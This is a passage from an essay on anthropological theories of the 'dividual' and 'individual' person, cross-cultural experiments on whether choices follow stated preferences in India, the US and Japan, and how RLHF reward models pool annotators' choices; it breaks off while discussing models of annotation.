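Busby calls the South Indian person "permeable" because substance flows from one person into another, while both stay whole and keep their gender. When a Mukkuvar woman sends cooked fish to her sister's house, something of her goes with it, but she remains complete. Strathern's Melanesian person is partible, made of male and female parts that can be detached. A Hagen man who hands over a pig detaches a relation that had been part of him. "Dividual" therefore refers to at least two conditions, and evidence that people in Kerala are permeable does not show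 that they are partible.

The two conditions also raise different doubts about a stated preference. A Hagen woman may want different things as a wife and as a sister. A Mukkuvar woman remains the same person in every relationship, but what she eats and whom she lives with can influence her. If the Bengalis whom Inden and Nicholas studied are right about brides, a bride's answer before her wedding may be a poor guide to her answer a year later.

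Hindu doctrine alone can't explain these ideas. The Mukkuvar are Catholics, and Busby notes that their Catholicism shares many ideas about persons and substance with local Hinduism. Some of the Bengalis in the marriage study were Muslims.

### Cooking children and building persons

Anthropologists in Africa had studied personhood since the 1930s without using the word "dividual". Meyer Fortes, who worked among the Tallensi in what is now northern Ghana, described it as something that people gain in stages. Initiation turned a child into an adult, but an adult became a full person only at death, as an ancestor. In the 1990s several Africanists turned to Melanesia for new concepts.

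Tsékénis did this with material from Batié, a chiefdom in the Grassfields of western Cameroon, where he lived from 1995 to 1997. Under the traditional rule there, men owned the fields and women owned the crops. A husband supplied meat, palm oil and salt, and his wife mixed them with the maize, beans and peanuts she had grown. The local term for marriage means "cooking inside the house", and people say a couple "cook" their children. Man and woman both contribute "water" or "blood" at conception, and the man's "water" keeps feeding the child until birth. Afterwards the child eats meals that combine both parents' work.

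Tsékénis reads the child as a composite of male and female, like a Hagen child. But his evidence is equally consistent with the child being a permeable person, since two people's substances flow into it. To show that the child is partible, he would need a case where the child later detaches one of those contributions and gives it to someone else.

Charles Piot studied the Kabre, who farm terraced hillsides in northern Togo. In *Remotely Global* (1999), he argues that Kabre persons consist of their relationships rather than simply having them, including relationships with spirits and ancestors. Much of his evidence concerns exchange. Two men might start with beer or a day's help in the fields, move on to grain and animals, and end with a lasting tie between their families. In Piot's account, the men make these exchanges in order to create that tie.

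Piot also denies that isolation preserved this way of life among the Kabre. Slave traders reached them first, followed by German and French colonial governments. Many Kabre moved south to grow crops for sale and spent part of their earnings on ceremonies back in the hills, so money from the market paid for more gifts. Someone's use of markets therefore doesn't show that he thinks of himself as a self-contained individual.

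Jean and John Comaroff describe a more competitive form of relational personhood among the Tswana of southern Africa. In their essay *On Personhood* (2001), a Tswana person is always under construction through work. The Tswana word for work, *tiro*, covers marrying, raising children, building up a herd and attracting dependants, as well as farming. A man who did these things well was "making himself" by adding relationships. Women had fewer ways to do this, since custom treated them as legal minors and kept them away from cattle. In an earlier essay, the Comaroffs report that migrants to the mines and cities used a different word for wage labour, borrowed from Afrikaans, because working for a white employer did not build up the worker as a person.

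This person is made of relationships, but he also has his own ambitions, and he can fail. He is neither permeable in Busby's sense nor partible in Strathern's. The philosophers Ifeanyi Menkiti and Kwame Gyekye disagreed about what follows morally if people have to earn personhood. The Comaroffs distrust any simple contrast with the West. In a passage that Tsékénis quotes, they call the autonomous person a set of signs and values, and add that "nowhere does it exist as an unmediated sociological reality".

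Rivals could also undo the person that others had helped to build. A man's most dangerous competitors were usually relatives on his father's side, who might use sorcery against him or reduce him to a dependant. Tswana called this "eating" him. An eaten man's body was still alive, but he had lost most of what had made him a person. Since an enemy could use whatever he knew, people showed different sides of themselves to different acquaintances and kept their plans quiet. If a stranger had asked a Tswana man what he wanted, the man would have had good reason to give an incomplete answer.

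## Is the contrast between dividuals and individuals true?

"People in Hagen are dividuals" can describe how Hageners conceive of persons, much as a legal historian describes what Romans meant by *persona*. It can also describe how Hageners experience themselves. Or a theorist can use it as a device to find out how many of her conclusions depend on assuming separate individuals. Anthropologists have often shifted from one of these uses to another, and an objection that succeeds against one may not apply to the others.

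An anthropologist can learn how people conceive of persons by studying what they say about persons, along with their rituals, names and food rules. These conceptions can affect how people answer questions. A Tamil bride who has grown up hearing that a good wife wants whatever her husband's family wants may give the family's wishes as her own, whether or not she shares them. She may also think the interviewer should have asked her mother-in-law.

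A report of experience needs more private evidence, such as diaries, life histories and long interviews. It would also have the largest consequences. If a wife could not tell her own wishes from her husband's, interviewing her separately would add no information, and counting both spouses' answers would count one wish twice.

Strathern used the dividual as a device for seeing what social theory would look like if it began from a different idea of the person, and Schram thinks Marriott did too. The device doesn't predict anyone's wishes. An economist could borrow it by asking whether a result still holds when the preference-holder is a couple or a lineage.

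### Concepts and selves

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz called the Western view of the person as a bounded, unique centre of awareness and judgment "a rather peculiar idea" among the world's cultures. Spiro (1993), in *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar"?*, replied that nobody was in a position to know, because anthropologists had studied the self in only a small fraction of societies. They had also used "self" in at least seven senses, from the whole person to someone's picture of herself, and had taken evidence about one as evidence about another.

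Spiro had nearly made this mistake in Burma. He went there to find out how people live if they accept the Buddhist doctrine of *anatta*, which denies that anyone has a permanent self. From the scriptures alone, he would have described a people without selves. After a few months he found that the villagers did not accept the doctrine. They felt that they had selves, and saw no point in earning merit for a better rebirth if somebody else was going to enjoy it.

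Geertz worked from symbols in Bali, where elaborate titles identify people by their place in a fixed order. He concluded that the Balinese saw themselves as temporary occupants of permanent roles. Spiro points out that Americans also describe someone as "a Park Avenue doctor", and nobody infers that the doctor has no sense of a private life. Unni Wikan, who interviewed Balinese people and watched them interact, heard that a great deal went on behind the roles. They kept up a cheerful manner partly because they feared that anyone they offended might use sorcery or poison against them. After a guest had left, a teacher asked Wikan, "Did you see how I made my face look bright?"

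A well-known experiment by Richard Shweder and Edmund Bourne had similar problems. They asked people in Chicago and in Orissa, in eastern India, to describe close acquaintances. About half of the Indian descriptions depended on context, such as how someone behaves with a particular relative, compared with 28% of the American ones. Shweder and Bourne took this as evidence that Indians do not separate a person from a role. But the 17 Americans were counselling psychologists, nursery-school teachers and members of a college fraternity, who had to describe the personalities of people they knew from that one setting. The 70 Indians could choose friends and neighbours, and their instructions mentioned behaviour as well as personality. When other researchers gave the task to 83 randomly chosen people in Chico, California, with instructions that included behaviour, 43% of the descriptions by those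 over fifty depended on context, which is closer to the Orissa figure than to the Chicago one.

Spiro also infers that nearly half of the Indians did not hold the supposedly Indian concept of the person. This goes too far, because the percentages are of descriptions, not people. The same man could have described his neighbour both as honest and as short-tempered with his brother.

Fieldworkers elsewhere in South Asia found that people with little freedom to act for themselves could still have a sense of a separate self. Katherine Ewing, who interviewed women in Pakistan, distinguished two kinds of autonomy. The women had little autonomy in dealing with their relatives, but in their own minds they were clearly separate from other people. A woman in this position may know what she wants and have no say in whether she gets it. Steven Parish, who studied the Newars of Nepal, suggested that people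 who believe food can carry moral qualities into them may still have a firm sense of where they end. If so, that sense of a boundary would explain why they worry about what crosses it.

The same gap between concept and experience appears in the West. Jane Wellenkamp and Douglas Hollan interviewed students in San Diego who had recently lost a relative. The students thought they ought to be strong and independent, and had tried to be, but they described the relative's death as partly their own.

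Spiro sometimes relies on psychoanalysis in his interpretations. For example, he suggests that the Balinese attribute their unconscious anger to other people, though he admits this is a guess. His main argument does not depend on psychoanalysis, and it is narrower than it first appears. He accepts that Dumont and Marriott described Indian norms accurately, and he expects selves to differ between societies, but not to fall into one Western type and one type for everyone else. Judging from Lowe's 2025 account, psychological anthropologists still hold a similar position.

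### What Tamils said they wanted

Mines (1994), in *Public Faces, Private Voices*, examined the question in Tamil Nadu, where Daniel had worked. He did not dispute Daniel's observations. His own assistant refused any food that Tamils class as cool, because he believed that he had a cool body and would catch a cold. But Mines doubted that such concerns were all there was to being a Tamil, and he thought that both Dumont and Marriott had portrayed Indians as the exact opposite of Westerners.

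After some questions about age and family, he asked people to describe the first personal goal or dream they could remember and what had come of it. Many talked for half an hour or longer before he needed to ask anything else.

A woman Mines calls Lakshmi had dreamed of marriage. At nineteen she joined her husband's large household in Madras, where her father-in-law controlled all the money and would not let her buy fruit for her children when they were ill. She tried to be a dutiful daughter-in-law, expecting that things would go well if she did. At twenty-nine she decided to take a degree in Hindi by correspondence, and her in-laws forbade it. Two years later her own father died. She could hardly walk without gasping, though the doctor found nothing physically wrong. She came to believe that nobody else was going to rescue her, and later told Mines, "Don't blame others." When she was thirty-nine,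 she persuaded her husband to stop guaranteeing his father's loans, and her father-in-law threw them out.

C. Sivakumar, the director of a state institution, had wanted to write. In his late twenties he had an offer to be a science writer in Delhi but took a post in Madras because his parents did not want him so far away. Later he spent nearly seven happy years in Hyderabad and considered marrying a woman of another caste. When his father died, his mother asked him to come home. He refused, then accepted a directorship in Madras. At forty-eight he was single, miserable and living with his mother. An economist looking only at his choices would conclude that he preferred Madras.

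People asked about their personal goals are likely to name some, so the method favours Mines's conclusion. Lakshmi was also fifty-two when she looked back on her life. By then she had come to value taking charge of it, and she may have made her younger self sound more decided than she was. Even so, her attempt at a degree and her misery are hard to explain if she had no wishes apart from her household's.

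These stories also do not describe people who want to be left alone. Lakshmi wanted control over how she looked after her children, and much of her later happiness came from them and her grandchildren. The Tamil word for individuality, *tanittuvam*, suggests a person separate from others, but Mines says that it also covers the relationships that make someone unique. In one shop he saw a very large portrait of an old man who had given the owner 60,000 rupees to start the business. The portrait honoured him as an individual for what he had done for someone else. Tamils also value some people's individuality more than others', and give the most recognition to leaders with many followers, whereas Americans profess to value everyone's equally.

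Many of his older informants had begun adulthood believing, like Lakshmi, that if they complied, others would look after them. They changed their minds after a death in the family or years of unhappiness. The same woman might therefore give different answers about what she wants at twenty and at fifty, without moving to a different culture.

### Gifts and money

Edward LiPuma, who worked among the Maring of highland Papua New Guinea, concluded that everyone has both dividual and individual aspects. In a passage quoted in *Kula Bodies*, he writes that "persons emerge precisely from that tension", and that the tension takes different forms at different times in history. Lambek (2013) also proposes two dimensions that all persons share. He calls one of them the forensic person, following John Locke. This is the continuous, unique actor whom others hold responsible for past acts. A Hagen husband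 who owes his wife for a pig is a forensic person in this sense because he will still owe the debt next year, however many relations went into producing the pig.

If everyone has both aspects, finding both in a given place explains very little. LiPuma's reference to history gives his view some content because it raises the question of what makes one aspect more prominent. Strathern had deliberately left that question out.

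Margaret Jolly thought this omission was a serious fault. In *Partible Persons and Multiple Authors* (1992), she admired the design of *The Gender of the Gift* but thought that it produced an anthropology that "exoticizes and eternalizes" other people. Strathern took the contrast between gifts and commodities from Chris Gregory, who had accepted that both kinds of exchange existed side by side in present-day Melanesia, but she assigned gifts to Melanesia and commodities to the West. Jolly cited Nicholas Thomas's argument that Pacific islanders had traded things as commodities before Europeans colonised them, and she and Roger Keesing wrote together about the mixed cultures that came out of colonial contact. She also doubted the Western half of the contrast, suggesting that in daily life Europeans and Australians often see one another as made by their relationships and know that other people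 can draw actions out of them.

Jolly's fieldwork on South Pentecost, in Vanuatu, raised a further difficulty. Men and women there produce yams and pigs together, but they are not equal authors of them, because people consider the men's work superior and the goods count as male when they are exchanged. This matters for any attempt to treat a shared product as evidence of a shared wish, since the people who made it may have had very different amounts of say in what happened to it.

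Strathern's answer, that her Melanesia was a fiction, defends the contrast as an analytical device, much as physicists can learn from imagining frictionless surfaces. But a reader who wants to know what people in Papua New Guinea now want also has to consider what the fiction leaves out, including wages, shops and land titles. Keir Martin has documented people there talking about things as theirs alone. Such talk should be very rare if Melanesians had no notion of the owner as a separate individual.

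However, talk of ownership does not settle whether people are dividuals or individuals. In *Dividuals, Individuals, or Possessive Individuals?*, Mosko (2013) draws on forty years of fieldwork among the North Mekeo, on the south coast of Papua New Guinea, during which buying and selling grew rapidly. He argues that villagers fitted these dealings into older patterns of exchange between partible persons, so that what looks like individualism is a temporary stage in a longer process. Similarly, if a Hagen man called a pig "mine" on the morning of a moka, an observer would have to see what he did with it that afternoon, and whose objections he accepted, to decide what he meant.

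### Christian individuals

The largest dispute over the contrast concerns Christianity, the religion of most Papua New Guineans. Joel Robbins studied the Urapmin, a small highland group who adopted charismatic Christianity. *What is an individual?* (Bialecki and Daswani, 2015) summarises his account. The Urapmin learned that God saves people one at a time, so each had to become an individual in Christ. But this ideal made little room for the sharing and care they expected of one another, and they worried that they were not individual enough.

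In *Partible penitents*, Mosko objected that Robbins and others had misunderstood Christianity, which he thinks treats persons as dividuals in Strathern's sense. *Unbecoming individuals* (Mosko 2015) extended the argument to the early church and to Luther and Calvin. On this reading, a believer who seems to stand alone before God is taking part in an exchange. He detaches part of himself, gives it up, and takes in something from God in return. Mosko distinguishes this person from the "possessive individual" of Western political and economic thought, who owns himself and owes society nothing for it.

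The history of the word "individual" gives some support for this. According to the critic Raymond Williams, whom Bialecki and Daswani quote, it meant "inseparable" in medieval theology, and writers used it of the Trinity, in which three persons form one God. To describe an individual was to give an example of the group he belonged to. People learned to think of an individual without reference to a group only from about the late sixteenth century.

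Robbins replied that Mosko ignored the many Melanesians who say that their conversion changed everything. Robbins has the better argument about the Urapmin, because it relies on a difficulty they describe themselves. Mosko may be right about Calvin but wrong about a highlander who has heard a sermon on personal salvation and wonders whether helping his cousin will distract him from his own.

Mosko's view is also hard to test. If every individual act can be a moment in a dividual process, it is difficult to think of anything a Melanesian could do that would count against it. An economist could make the opposite view just as hard to test by treating every gift as an individual's investment. Both descriptions would fit a man who gives away a pig, but we couldn't use either to predict whether he will give one next year.

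Christianity is not the only source of individualism outside the West. Magnus Course found that the Mapuche of Chile think of people as entering relationships by their own choice. Bialecki and Daswani report that he traces this idea to Mapuche philosophy, not to missionaries or colonial rule.

### Two feasts in Auhelawa

Schram's work on Normanby Island shows how people handle the two ideas when they bury someone. Auhelawa people call the customary mourning feast *bwabwale* and the Christian one, with its shared meal, *masele*, or "light". Bwabwale divides everyone present into two sides: the dead person's matrilineage and its supporters, and the visitors who owe the matrilineage respect. A visitor may not eat the food he gives. When Schram's adoptive mother helped to cook at such a feast, she used only the hosts' saucepans, because using her own would have made them forbidden to her.

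In masele, the mourners are individuals in that each is complete without the others, but nobody expects them to have different tastes. A congregation should have "one mind" when it prays, and preachers talk about what "you and I" believe, never what "I" believe. Choosing by personal taste, as a Western consumer chooses between brands of coffee, would be out of place at either kind of feast.

When a Catholic woman died in August 2004, her eldest son announced prayers, a burial and a shared meal, with another small meal on Monday. He ran a large trade store and usually spoke of custom as a relic. He also wanted Saturday's sports matches and market to go ahead, though people would normally cancel them out of respect. Everyone understood that he did not want an exchange of gifts.

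But parts of the custom kept appearing. The gravediggers ate separately because they had touched the corpse. Before the meal, a host dabbed water on some visitors' hands to release them from a ban on washing they had taken on less than a day earlier. On Monday, people heard a conch shell, the traditional signal that a party is coming with gifts. Men from another lineage walked in with a pig, baskets of yams and a tall pole hung with more yams, and planted the pole in the middle of the village. Schram asked the son what was happening. "I don't know," he said, half joking. "I'm a bit scared!" One of the visitors later said his uncle had told him to bring the gifts, and that "everything changed" when they arrived.

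The son and the visitors preferred different kinds of feast, and the visitors got theirs. An economist could fairly describe the result this way, but the description leaves out that they also disagreed about who was taking part. The son had invited fellow Christians to a meal, and the visitors had come as one lineage to another. His preference was clear, but he could not satisfy it by himself, because a meal is among equals only if the guests treat it that way.

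The second feast, in January 2006, had the opposite outcome. A lineage was putting cement headstones on the graves of several members, including a Methodist pastor. Hosts and visitors argued over whether visitors could bring gifts, and the workers found that the wooden frame for the pastor's headstone was too long, though they had measured it carefully. Everyone agreed that his spirit had taken offence. Before he died, he had asked his children to hold only a masele for him. The next morning both groups went up to the cemetery together, asked his forgiveness, and prayed that he would ask God to forgive them too. They then finished the grave and shared a meal.

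So the mourners became equal Christians by obeying a dead kinsman, to whom each had a different tie. Schram concludes that masele worked on this occasion because it drew on the logic of bwabwale. The dead man's wish decided the matter. A normative individualist need not count that wish, since he can count the children's wish to honour their father instead. But he would then have to explain why none of the children could change the decision by changing their minds.

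Two feasts are a small sample, and in 2004 Schram had lived in Auhelawa for only about three months. He admits that he was trying to interpret the first feast as custom, encouraged by the people explaining it to him. His evidence also shows much less about how the feasts felt than about what people did and how they explained it. But the mourners themselves were arguing about the two kinds of feast, so his evidence does not depend on a theory that only an anthropologist can see.

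### Open to others

Smith (2012), in *From dividual and individual selves to porous subjects*, judged that decades of criticism had left the contrast explaining little. He proposed separating the self from the human subject, and developing the philosopher Charles Taylor's contrast between porous and buffered selves instead. A porous self is open to spirits, curses and powers outside it, while a buffered self has a boundary between mind and world, so it experiences a curse as only words and a bad mood as only a mood.

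These terms have an advantage over "dividual", since a porous self is still a self. The Balinese teacher who feared sorcery had plenty of private thoughts, and feared what someone else might do to the person who had them. A self can also be more or less porous. The Auhelawa workers presumably knew that a piece of wood can be too long because somebody has cut it badly, but on that day they looked for a person behind it. But Taylor tied the buffered self to the modern West, and anyone who sorts whole populations into porous and buffered will face Spiro's objection again, since some Europeans consult mediums.

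The contrast still holds as a claim about how people act on different occasions. The shopkeeper who tried to keep gifts out of his mother's funeral took part in exchanges at other people's, without becoming a different kind of person in between. People in Auhelawa can act as one side of an exchange between lineages or as members of a congregation, and often do both in the same afternoon. Lakshmi could put the household first as a daughter-in-law and still want, as a mother, to get her children out of it.

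This differs from the claim that the world contains two kinds of people. If that claim were true, an economist could choose a model by learning which kind lived in a country. If the frame varies with the occasion, he needs to know what people think they are doing when they answer him, who else is listening, and whether they can refuse the role others give them. Societies may still differ in which frames people have available and how often they use each, and experiments on choice can test some of those differences. But no one could have learned what Sivakumar wanted from an average for India or from his address in Madras.

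## Do people everywhere treat a choice as an expression of personal preference?

Economists and AI developers infer people's preferences from their choices, which works only if people tend to choose what they prefer. Psychologists can test this by asking people how much they like several things, letting them choose one, and checking whether they choose the one they said they liked best.

Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, tested this question in a series of experiments with college students in Mumbai and northern California. They looked for students who lived in similar ways. The Mumbai students came from middle- and upper-class families, watched MTV and Hollywood films, and had about 2,500 rupees a month to spend as they liked. Poverty or inexperience with shopping would therefore be unlikely to explain any difference in how the two groups chose.

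### Liking a pen and taking it

The researchers first checked whether both groups had stable preferences. They showed 90 Indian and 88 American students pictures of 72 everyday items, such as cups, shirts and umbrellas, and asked them to rate each one from 1 to 4, then rate them all again. They expected the Indians to answer more slowly and less consistently, but found no reliable difference. Indian students took 1.75 seconds per rating and Americans 1.65. Indians gave the same rating the second time for 60% of the items, and Americans for 63%. If anything, the Indians distinguished more sharply between items.

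When students had to pick the item they liked most from four similar ones, Indians took longer than Americans, averaging 4.25 seconds against 3.79 (d = 0.37). The d value is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. To show that Indians were not just slow with four pictures at once, the researchers asked another 59 Indian students either to choose a pair of shoes or to find the pair without laces. Finding the laceless pair took about a second less than choosing a pair. This is a weak check, because no Americans did the task and a missing lace is easy to spot.

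Next, 30 students in each country rated 64 items and then chose from sets of four. Americans chose the item they had rated highest in 73% of the sets, and Indians in 63% (d = 0.90). These choices were hypothetical, so the researchers also offered students a real pen. On each campus, students rated five black gel pens on qualities such as look and ink, then chose one to keep. Of the 49 Americans, 84% chose the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62% of the 60 Indians (φ = 0.24, where 0 means no association between country and choosing the favourite). A random pick would be the favourite 20% of the time. Students' ratings therefore predicted their choices well in both countries, though better in California.

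The Indian students might have felt that ten minutes' work did not entitle them to the most valuable pen. To test this, the researchers asked 102 more Indian students to estimate each pen's cost, and found that the estimates did not help predict which pen they took. In another study they mention, how practical an item seemed predicted Indians' choices better than Americans'.

These psychologists use "preference" to mean liking, which is narrower than what an economist means. A student who likes the slim pen more but takes the sturdy one may be following his total preference, which takes all his reasons into account. His choice then reveals that preference, but it is misleading as evidence of which pen he likes more.

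### When someone else chooses

In another experiment, the researchers let 68 American and 97 Indian students choose a pen. For some students, the experimenter then took the pen back, explained that it was the last of its kind, and gave them a different one. This was usually the pen that the previous student had freely chosen, so students in both conditions rated much the same pens. Americans liked an imposed pen far less than a chosen one (d = 1.01), while Indians liked both equally. Because of a clerical error, the Americans used a seven-point scale and the Indians a four-point one. The pattern was the same in a further experiment without that error, in which the experimenter simply said, "Here, I choose this pen for you" (d = 0.77 for the Americans, and no reliable difference for the Indians).

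People outside the Western middle class also care who chooses for them. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) gave puzzles to European American and Asian American children aged seven to nine. Each child worked on a puzzle chosen by the child, the experimenter or the child's mother. European American children did best when they chose for themselves. According to *To increase engagement, offer less*, Asian American children were most motivated when their mothers had chosen. Like the European American children, they worked harder on a puzzle they had chosen themselves than on one the experimenter had chosen, but the difference was smaller.

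For the Asian American children, a mother's choice and a stranger's choice had different effects. A child may work hard on the puzzle her mother chose because she trusts her mother to know what she enjoys, or because she wants to please her. Either way she has wishes of her own, though in the second case the wish is more about her mother than about puzzles.

For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), Leslie Blackhall and colleagues asked 800 people aged 65 or over about a much more serious decision. They recruited 200 people from each of four ethnic groups at senior centres in Los Angeles.

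| Group | A patient should be told of a diagnosis of metastatic cancer | The patient should decide about life support |
|---|---|---|
| European Americans | 87% | 65% |
| African Americans | 88% | 60% |
| Mexican Americans | 65% | 41% |
| Korean Americans | 47% | 28% |

Mexican and Korean Americans tended to think that the family should decide about life support. The survey asked who should make the decision, not which treatment anyone wanted. A Korean American widow who wants her children to decide may still have firm views about ventilators, and wanting them to decide is itself a preference. The figures are a poor guide to any one patient, since more than a quarter of the Korean Americans wanted the patient to decide and about a third of the European Americans did not.

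### Whether it was a choice at all

A student asked to take one of five pens will almost certainly see a choice, but in ordinary life people may do one thing rather than another without thinking of it as choosing. In *What Counts as a Choice?* (2010), Savani, Markus and three colleagues reported that Americans were more likely than Indians to describe the same behaviour as a choice. In one experiment described in Savani's dissertation, *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences* (2010), participants watched a video of an actor spending time in his apartment, and Americans counted more choices than Indians did. In others, Americans were more likely to call a real-life decision a choice if it was important, whereas Indians were more likely to if it was unimportant. An economist would say that Sivakumar, the director who gave up Hyderabad for Madras, made a choice of city, but Sivakumar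 may have thought he was doing what a son does when his father dies.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *What Counts as a Choice?*, an online record of replications, lists three. Safin and colleagues (2019) found that Indians clicked to mark choices less often than Americans did. The averages were nearly identical to the original ones, and there was no such gap in a control condition. A replication by Boyce and colleagues (2023) failed.

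The remaining replication, part of a 2018 project in many countries, tested the narrower claim that Indians more readily see an action as a choice when it involves responding to someone else. In the original study, Indians described 71% of such actions as choices, against 61% of personal ones. In the replication, 122 participants in Indian university laboratories described 63% of each kind as choices. FORRT also lists two reanalyses of the original data. The 2020 reanalysis was mostly successful, but the 2022 one reproduced only two of the five results it covered. The claim that Americans see more choices than Indians do still has some support, but the narrower claim now has very little.

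### Two kinds of self, or several

Savani and his colleagues expected these differences because of a theory that Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama published in 1991, in *Culture and the Self*. Hernandez and Iyengar (2001) explain the theory in *What Drives Whom?*. Westerners tend to have an independent self, meaning that they see themselves as a set of attributes that stay the same in every role, and try to discover and express them. People in Asia tend to have an interdependent self, centred on their relationships, and try to fit in with what the people close to them expect. Someone with an independent self can pick a pen as a small way of showing who they are, while someone with an interdependent self has less reason to treat the choice that way and may think it better to hold a desire back. Hernandez and Iyengar infer that Westerners should be most motivated by what they start themselves,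 and Asians by what their group starts, which fits the results for the children with their mothers' puzzles.

The idea of an interdependent self resembles that of a dividual, and Spiro's objection to sorting humanity into two types applies to both. The theory also fits some of the evidence poorly, since it led the researchers to expect weaker likings in Mumbai, which they did not find.

In *When Norms Loom Larger Than the Self* (2015), Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues proposed that Indians and Americans have the same norm about choosing, but that Indians are more motivated to follow it. They asked 188 people online how their society would view Rita, a young professional. Some read that she shops only by what she likes, and others that she also considers what is practical and what people will think. In both countries, people expected society to view the second Rita more favorably (6.00 versus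 5.54 on a seven-point scale). Both scores are well above the midpoint, so people expected society to approve of both Ritas, although the researchers describe the result as disapproval of the first.

The researchers then tried to make students in Bangalore and at Stanford feel watched. After each choice, the students said whether it had been easy or difficult, and some of them saw a drawing of smiling or frowning eyes beside each answer. Indians took a favourite item in 75% of their choices without the eyes and 68% with them. Americans did so in 83% without the eyes and 87% with them, which was not a reliable difference. The difference between the two countries without the eyes was not reliable either, but with only 112 students, a real gap could easily have gone undetected.

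In a larger online experiment, 506 people typed out a paragraph saying either that their society admires people who follow their own preferences or that it looks down on people who follow only their own preferences. Indians chose their favourite shoes in 7.1 choices out of ten after typing the first version and 6.5 after typing the second. Americans chose theirs in about 7.5 after typing either version. In a final experiment, Indians also relied less on their own liking when they chose after hearing that their values were unlike those of most Indians, which should have made them want to fit in.

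These shifts are real but small, at less than one choice in ten. The result with the eyes only just met the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.046, against a threshold of 0.05). It is also hard to reconcile with earlier experiments by Savani and Markus, in which having an actual friend watch Indian students choose made no detectable difference.

Drawings of faces had the opposite effect on Japanese students from the one they had on Indians, though the effect should be the same if interdependent selves explain the Indian results. In *Do You Always Choose What You Like?*, Uchida, Savani and colleagues (2017) gave 51 students in Japan and 42 at Columbia University in New York the same kind of task, and scored each choice higher the better the student had ranked the item. Without faces, the Japanese averaged 2.71 and the Americans 2.94. With faces, the averages were 2.89 and 2.88.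 Uchida and colleagues suggest that a social setting makes Japanese people more aware of their own attitudes and Indians more aware of what others expect, but they did not test this.

In a separate survey of about 750 adults, Americans worried more than Japanese people did about losing face by acting against their stated opinions (4.95 against 3.89 on a seven-point scale). This complicates the usual interpretation of the American results. A Californian who has just told an experimenter which pen he likes may take it partly because he does not want to look inconsistent. If so, his choice matches his liking so well partly because of what he thinks others expect.

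Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Beyond the "East–West" Dichotomy*, tested the theory on a much wider range of people. They surveyed more than 7,000 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries and needed seven dimensions to describe the answers. One runs from directing oneself to being open to influence, another from expressing oneself to keeping harmony, and a third from relying on oneself to depending on others. Some of the patterns fitted Markus and Kitayama's predictions, but groups combined independence on some dimensions with interdependence on others, and there was no simple division between the West and everyone else. A single scale from independent to interdependent would poorly describe a woman who makes up her own mind about a job but keeps quiet about it for the sake of peace at home. A comparison of two countries can't show which of these dimensions affects the choice of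 a pen, because the countries may differ on several at once.

### Students, workers and countries

Most participants in the choice experiments were students, though the online samples were older. Tripathi, Cervone and Savani (2018), in *Are the Motivational Effects of Autonomy-Supportive Conditions Universal?*, studied corporate professionals and found that instructions stressing autonomy affected the motivation of Indians and Americans differently. So some difference between the countries extends beyond students, at least to educated people with good jobs.

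Social class can matter as much as country. Savani and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which working-class European Americans liked a pen no better when they had chosen it themselves, as was true of the students in Mumbai. *Social Class Differences in Consumer Choices* (2016) also found that working-class people were more sensitive than middle-class people to what others chose. Nationality is also a crude measure of culture, since 18 of the 42 "American" students at Columbia were of East or South Asian background.

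We also can't infer much about larger decisions from how people choose pens. The 2008 researchers limited their conclusions to everyday purchases by educated young people in cities, excluding careers and marriage. They do mention a 1995 survey that asked people whether they would marry someone who had every quality they wanted but whom they did not love. About half of the Indians said yes, compared with 5% of the Americans. People who said yes may still care a great deal about whom they marry, but judge a spouse by qualities other than love.

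None of these experiments suggests that some people lack preferences. The researchers could tell that a student in Mumbai had passed over his favourite pen because he had just told them which one it was. People differ in how closely their choices follow their preferences, and for the same person this can depend on who seems to be watching. An economist who assumed that each student took their favourite pen would have been right about 84% of the Americans and 62% of the Indians, but would have had to ask the students to identify the exceptions.

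## What does preference learning assume about who holds a preference?

Unlike the psychologists in Mumbai, developers who train language models on human choices usually have no separate ratings to check those choices against. They also have to decide whom to attribute each choice to, and with the standard method they can easily do this without noticing.

### From two replies to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a prompt and two replies from a language model. An annotator, usually a paid worker, reads both and picks the better one. Developers gather many thousands of these comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, which gives any reply a score, r. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the reward model is often another language model in which developers have replaced the final layer with one that outputs a single number.

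The Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that an annotator picks A. A 1-point lead for A raises the chance to 73%, and a 3-point lead raises it to 95%. Developers adjust the scores until these probabilities best fit the annotators' choices. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A gap measures how reliably people pick A over B, not how much they care. Someone who always picks the slightly better-worded reply produces a larger gap than someone torn between two replies that matter a great deal to him.

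Developers then train the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the ideal result, in which a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose A and B were equally likely at first and A scores 1.39 more. With β = 1, A becomes four times as likely as B, and with β = 3, about 64 times as likely. A modest gap in the annotators' choices can therefore lead the model to give one reply almost every time.

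Some newer methods drop parts of this sequence. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this does not provide a "theory of whose preferences count". Developers also increasingly have a language model make the comparisons, often by applying a written list of principles called a constitution. People's preferences then enter the process earlier, when somebody chooses the principles.

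### Whose answer it is

The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the person who holds the preference. Ernst Zermelo had already worked out much of the same mathematics to rate chess players. Developers introduce the assumption of a bounded individual when they collect and combine answers. They ask one annotator at a time, alone at a screen, and seldom ask what role he is answering in. Then they pool his answers with everyone else's.

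Standard preference learning pools annotators' judgments instead of modelling each person's preferences separately. P(A preferred to B) is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A. Halpern and colleagues note that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. The reward model can therefore contain a ranking that no annotator holds.

Developers also disagree about whose judgment an annotator is giving. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes the extension, evidence and authority models. In the extension model, annotators answer as the designers would if they had time. In the evidence model, they give designers evidence about matters such as whether a reply is harmful or what the public thinks of it. In the authority model, a representative group of annotators acts as a small legislature, and its answers count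 because of who its members are.

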